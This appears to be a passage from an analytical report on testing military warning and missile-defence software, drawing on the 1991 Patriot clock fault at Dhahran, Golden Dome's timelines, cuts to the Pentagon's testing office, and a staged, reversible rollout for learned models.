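An independent check greatly reduces the testing needed. Two independent checks that each fail once in a thousand events, like the satellites and radars in the earlier example, will fail together only once in a million. Testers can support the one-in-a-thousand rate for each check with 3,000 events, or 50 days at 60 a day. But they have assumed that the checks are independent, and demonstrating that directly would take three million events.

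Programs written separately don't necessarily fail independently. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 programmers each wrote software to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. Across a million tests, several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could establish independence at the very low failure rates that matter. The different physics of a heat sensor and a radar is therefore a better reason to expect independent failures than having two teams write different code.

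Mathematical proof can also replace some testing. The Department of Defense recommends complementing physical tests with formal methods, in which engineers state a property precisely and prove that the software always has it. A proof can find errors that a short test can miss, such as the Patriot fault that led to 28 deaths in 1991. The battery's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer's stored value for a tenth was too small by about a ten-millionth of a second. The resulting error was less than 0.03 seconds after eight hours, but a third of a second after 100 hours. In a third of a second the incoming missile travelled more than half a kilometre, and the radar looked for it in the wrong place. To prove that the clock error stayed within a safe limit, an engineer would have had to state how long the battery could run, and the proof would have failed for 100 hours.

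Learned models are much harder to verify mathematically, because nobody can write a mathematical definition of what a missile launch looks like. Engineers can prove narrower properties, for instance that a slight change in brightness will not alter the model's answer for a particular image. They can prove more about the ordinary software around the model. It would be useful, for example, to prove that the system cannot send a message confirming an attack unless the satellite and the radar have each reported it separately. This would not show whether the two reports are true.

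The third way is to let the system do less, so that there is less to prove. If its alerts only send people to shelter and the commander accepts one false alert in a hundred, a test of 300 events without an error is enough, and that takes five days' work. A model that may add suspicious hot spots to the crew's list but never remove any can't cause a new missed launch, unless it adds so many that the crew overlooks the real one. If an air defence battery may fire automatically only at objects on a ballistic path with no aircraft nearby, testers don't need to prove that its model can tell a fighter jet from a cruise missile.

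The guidebook also includes a design called runtime assurance. A simple program, which engineers can test thoroughly, monitors a complicated one and switches to a basic backup if the complicated program goes outside set limits. This works well if the backup is safe, such as returning an aircraft to level flight. A missile battery under attack has no such safe backup, because holding fire can kill people. For warning software, the backup could be the older program and the raw sensor data, which crews already know how to use.

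## What happens to testing when a system is wanted quickly?

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. The US Army had known about the clock fault in its Patriot batteries for two weeks, and engineers had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

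### Dhahran, 1991

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how a tiny rounding error grew large enough to keep the system from tracking a missile. The Army had designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, its batteries stayed in one place and faced Scuds, which flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft.

After Patriot's radar detects a missile, the software predicts where the missile will be at the next look and ignores echoes from outside that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the clock, which counts in tenths of a second. A tenth has endless digits in binary, as a third does in decimals, so the computer cut it short to fit a 24-bit register, making the stored value slightly too small. The error of 0.000000095 seconds per tick grew to 0.34 seconds over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours.

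| Hours since the last restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres | 20% |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres | 50% |
| 48 | 0.16 seconds | 330 metres | 120% |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres | 250% |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. GAO's distances for the shift imply a missile speed of 2 kilometres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 1.7 kilometres a second, and at that speed the shift after 100 hours would still be about 575 metres.

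On 11 February the Army's Patriot office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Israeli commanders had connected data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had decided against it because they thought the recorders might shut the system down.

The range gate shifts in proportion to running time, so a 20 per cent shift after eight hours means a 50 per cent shift after 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this, because they assumed that other crews never ran their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. Four days later, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

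The Army corrected the software in five days but took ten more to deliver it, because it had to arrange transport in wartime. Crews could have avoided the fault without the new software by restarting the computer every eight hours. Each restart set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so this would have taken each battery less than five minutes a day. The Army could have sent crews a message telling them to do this as soon as it understood the Israeli data.

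Dhahran supports both sides of the argument about speed. The Army had hurriedly adapted Patriot to a new kind of target, and the only endurance test GAO mentions came after the war. But the Army also changed the software six times during the conflict, and delivering the last change sooner would probably have saved the 28 soldiers killed there.

### Golden Dome's deadline

Guetlein said in August 2026 that the president had asked for Golden Dome's first capabilities by the summer of 2028, according to Defense Daily. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) gives an earlier target of the end of 2027 for an early version.

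The first stage of Golden Dome will mostly connect weapons and sensors that the armed forces already own, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). This is quicker than inventing new ones, but it puts much of the new risk in the links and shared software, which are as yet untested in war.

The programme held its first large tests in the summer of 2026, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to DefenseScoop, Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the tests were meant to validate the command software and new "sensor-to-shooter linkages". He said they covered larger distances than any earlier tests and that the next ones would be "bigger and more complex". DefenseScoop's account includes no scores or information on how the software treated friendly or harmless objects.

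Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a more triumphant account of what seems to be the June test, saying in a statement quoted by The Debrief that a system had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" the incoming drones and cruise missiles. But Gibson said that the programme's aim was "to learn where failure is". If the system destroyed every target, the test did not show where it fails. Hegseth did not say how many targets there were. Even 20 hits out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

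An operational test also needs ordinary crews who know who gives which orders. Engineers usually describe how people will use a system before they design it, and testers check the finished system against that description. For Golden Dome, this sequence is partly reversed. The military task force preparing to operate it has worked since February with about 300 people from companies and agencies to draft the description, and was due to meet again at the end of October. Its deputy commander told reporters that "there's a lot we still have to figure out". The Army has set aside an air defence unit for the job, but the unit can't rehearse the procedures until they are finished.

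A shortage of money may threaten the tests more than the deadline does. The Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal 2027 through a special budget bill, and only about $400 million through its ordinary budget. The Senate majority leader has indicated that the bill is unlikely to pass. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in November that the programme might not have enough money. DefenseScoop reported that further tests depend on the 2027 funding. If the funding shrinks but the deadline stays, tests would be tempting to cut, since the damage would show only later.

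### Four gates for interceptors in orbit

The Space Force is developing the space-based interceptors through a contest with four stages, or gates. Guetlein described them to Defense Daily as follows:

- Gate one covers the design and tests of components.
- Gate two is building something that can go into space.
- Gate three is proving that it works there.
- Gate four is proving that it works as part of Golden Dome.

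Only then, Guetlein said, will the Pentagon decide whether the interceptors are affordable in large numbers and whether to produce them.

This is a sensible safeguard against buying a weapon before anyone knows that it works. The first gate also seems to have been a real test. Guetlein said in August, before seeing the results, that all the competitors looked likely to continue. But on 30 November Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* reported that officials had dropped three companies from the software contest and two from the contest to build the mechanism that fires the interceptor. SpaceX was dropped from the software contest but is still competing to build hardware.

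The prizes reward speed as well as success. According to Bloomberg reporting summarised by the Arms Control Association, each team that passes the second gate wins $126 million, and the first to finish wins another $40 million. To pass, a team must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, in flight tests that begin in 2027. These tests will measure whether the interceptor can reach its target, but not whether the system would choose the right target. Gate four is the natural place to test that. Testers could include launches that the system must leave alone, such as a rocket carrying a satellite, and fail any competitor whose interceptor fires. Guetlein's public description does not include such a test.

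### Fewer testers and hidden reports

While the programme is moving quickly, DOT&E, the office that judges whether American weapons are ready, has lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shed functions that were "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory". In the order, he put the savings at $300 million a year and said that the office was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. He later described the wider policy in a speech quoted by Military Times (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

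GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of staff cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. Published figures for the cuts differ because sources count different things. GAO counts authorised civilian posts, filled or not. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of the 126 posts were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted everyone in the office, including military staff. The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, has its own count of the programmes that DOT&E oversees.

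| What the figure counts | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) | GAO |
| Authorised civilian posts for space and strategic weapons | 14 (May 2025) | 3 (June 2025), 9 (January 2026) | GAO |
| All staff, civilian and military | 94 (May 2025) | 46 (planned) | Military Times |
| Programmes overseen | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | GAO |
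| Programmes overseen, separate count | 251 | 152 | POGO |

DOT&E staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the order had stopped work on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which stored the data. The fall in the number of programmes DOT&E oversees is weaker evidence of harm, because it removed some whose testing was complete or that the Pentagon had cancelled. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded faults, but did not identify a weapon that had.

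The gap is largest in the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons, the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such projects. Its staff worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires elsewhere. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to write oversight of these projects into law.

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E also removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* That worry is reasonable, because the reports list weaknesses and a language model can search thousands of pages in minutes.

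Removing the links did little to address it. Anyone who knew a file's address could still open it on 17 August, and POGO has since published copies. An adversary's intelligence service would surely have saved them years ago. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth asking him to restore the reports (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They pointed out that the law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version. POGO cites another law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

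The loss matters particularly for missile defence, where outsiders know about gaps such as Patriot's lack of an accredited model only because DOT&E published its findings. The Pentagon could better address its worry by withholding specific technical details from future reports while still publishing the judgements.

### The case for fielding early

People can also die while a defence system waits for a perfect test. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Lieutenant General Collins listed Iranian attacks in April 2024, October 2024, June 2025 and March 2026. The first included more than 100 ballistic missiles and the second more than 200. Three soldiers died at Tower 22, a base in Jordan that had no weapon, tested or untested, to shoot down a drone.

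Warning software has also been delayed. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* cites an upgrade to the computers at Cheyenne Mountain, the NORAD command centre in Colorado, that was running eight years late in 1992. The delay kept crews on equipment that the Air Force had already decided to replace.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) explains why formal testing often checks weapons against outdated requirements. The Pentagon fixes a weapon's requirements near the start of a programme and may run the final operational test years later. By then the enemy has changed, so a weapon can meet all its requirements and still fail against the current threat.

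The board recommends continuous testing, in which developers repeatedly build a version, test it, collect feedback and revise it. It cites companies that put diagnostic software in phones and cars to report faults after sale. It notes that armed forces learn much about a system only after the official tests end, and wants developers to receive that knowledge.

This method suits Ukraine because frequent drone attacks expose faults within days. Ukraine's rising interception rates are consistent with its forces correcting faults quickly, but better crews or changes in Russian tactics could also explain them.

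The argument for using new software before formal testing is finished can be strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attack drones arrive each week, and that the present software lets through 300 while a new version would let through 200. If formal testing takes 26 weeks, waiting for it lets through 2,600 drones that the new version would have stopped.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the new version has a serious fault, which makes it let through 600 drones a week until crews notice and reinstall the old one. If they notice after a week, the fault lets through 300 extra drones, or 60 on average given the one-in-five chance. The average gain from fielding early is four-fifths of 2,600, or 2,080 drones stopped, so early fielding still stops about 2,000 more drones on balance. If crews were slow to notice, a formal test running at the same time would find the fault by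 week 26. By then the fault would have let through an average of 1,560 extra drones, still fewer than the 2,080 gained.

The board therefore advises testing earlier and more often, which requires testers. GAO took a similar view in December 2025, when it made 13 recommendations about involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and asking users for feedback. According to GAO, the Pentagon fully agreed with seven and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of the recommendations. Cutting DOT&E may reduce paperwork, but it also leaves fewer people who can join projects at the start.

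### When the first serious error may be the last

The approach in the drone example works because crews notice the fault within a week and can survive its consequences. If neither were true, the conclusion would be the opposite.

Suppose the old software of a nuclear warning system would detect 98 per cent of large attacks, and a new version would detect 99 per cent if it worked properly. Suppose also that there is one chance in five that the new version has a serious fault that would hide any large attack. Ordinary launches would not reveal the fault, because they come one at a time. If a force replaces the old software immediately, its chance of detecting a large attack falls from 98 to about 79 per cent (four-fifths of 99). The force could not discover the fault and switch back beforehand, because the first evidence of it would be the attack itself.

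| Task | What crews can learn from | How an error becomes visible | Likely cost of the first serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping drones in Ukraine | Hundreds of drones a day | An impact, or the loss of a friendly drone | Equipment, sometimes lives |
| Theatre warning | Test launches and a few large attacks | An impact without a warning, or a warning without an impact | Needless sheltering, or deaths |
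| Firing near crewed aircraft | Thousands of flights, very few wrong shots | The loss of an aircraft | The crew or passengers |
| Confirming a nuclear attack | Single launches and false alarms | A check against other sensors, or an impact | Possibly a nuclear war |

Using a system often doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from its errors. American and Israeli crews both operated Patriot during the Gulf War, but only the Israelis recorded data, so only they could find the clock fault. After eight hours of running, the fault was measurable but still harmless, which gave the Army time to act. A machine-learning model may give no such early sign with a new kind of missile, because it can go from right to confidently wrong on the first example.

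People can still learn some things about a nuclear warning system by using it. The Soviet armed forces put their satellites on duty with known problems, and the false alarm of 1983 exposed another one. NORAD repaired its equipment after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. These errors were survivable because officers treated the computers' reports as unconfirmed. If a system had acted on its own output, the same false alarm might have started a war before anyone could correct the fault. Fielding a new system early is therefore much safer if it can only advise.

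Golden Dome's Patriot, THAAD and Aegis weapons have been used against real attacks abroad, and their crews have learned from those attacks. The new software that links these weapons across the United States won't have a comparable record, because missiles are rarely fired at American cities. The program's managers therefore can't rely on real attacks to reveal faults in the links, however quickly they can send out corrections.

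### Introducing a system in stages

A force can get some of the benefit of speed without accepting all the risk by widening what a new system may do step by step. The Missile Defense Agency's radar in Alaska is a loose precedent. The agency fielded it in late 2021, but in June 2025 it was still awaiting the Space Force's operational acceptance, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025). A learned model for missile warning could move through stages like these after a period of shadow running:

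| Stage | What the model may do | Evidence needed to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Add events to the crew's list, never remove any | 300 launches without a miss | A miss that the old software caught |
| Limited use | Send theatre alerts for one region after an operator approves | 3,000 launches there without a serious error | Unfamiliar data, or unusual disagreement with the old software |
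| Wider use | Send theatre alerts by itself within set limits | Fresh evidence for each new region and missile type | The same, or any change to the model |

The numbers follow from the 3/*n* rule and could be stricter. The limits can't widen everywhere at once because launches accumulate more slowly in some regions. At 18 to 60 launches a day, it takes five to 17 days to reach 300. If only one launch in ten comes from a particular region, it takes 500 days to four and a half years to reach 3,000 there. Commanders in a hurry might accept 300 launches for alerts that only send people to shelter, but not for anything that fires.

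A model's performance inside its limits is little evidence of how it would perform outside them. The model should therefore keep running as an adviser in the regions where it may not yet act. Its alerts there would do no harm and would provide evidence for deciding whether to widen the limits.

The system should return to the old software automatically, because a busy crew may not notice that anything has changed. At Dhahran the right trigger would have been a timer. For a learned model, one possible trigger is disagreement with the old software. In the earlier example of shadow running, the two programs disagreed on 40 of roughly 1,790 launches in a month, or 1.3 a day. If disagreements occur at random, six or more in a day would happen by chance about once in 400 days, so six in a day looks like a good trigger.

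This trigger would work badly during a war. At the same rate of disagreement, an attack with 300 missiles would produce nearly seven disagreements, and the system would switch its own software in the middle of the attack. The trigger should depend on the share of launches in dispute rather than the number, and crews should see both programs' results during the fighting. Testers also need to rehearse the switch.

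Returning to the old system is possible only if it still exists. Today a typical American air defence unit has its own radar, interceptors and command post, so it can fight alone if a wider network fails. Golden Dome is meant to break up these units. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the Army's space and missile defence forces, told reporters that the aim was to use "any sensor, best shooter", wherever each was. That could improve the defence a good deal, but a launcher with no radar or command post nearby would have no backup if the network failed. Keeping some complete units at the most important sites would preserve the old system but make the network less efficient.

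The last choice is who may stop the new system. The officer on watch should be able to return it to the previous stage immediately, without asking permission. This is safer than switching a defence off, as the Air Force in effect did when it withdrew Patriot's authority to fire in 2003. However, the officer at Dhahran could have restarted the system but did not know there was a reason to. The people who knew about the fault were in Alabama, and the message they sent was vague. Engineers who see data from every site therefore also need the authority to impose a limit, such as a maximum running time, on all sites the same day, while they work on a repair.

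Widening the limits should be harder than narrowing them. Whoever approves widening them should have the test results and no stake in the delivery date. That rules out Guetlein's office, which has to deliver by 2028. DOT&E is independent enough for the job, but in January 2026 it had nine authorised civilian posts for all American space and strategic weapons.
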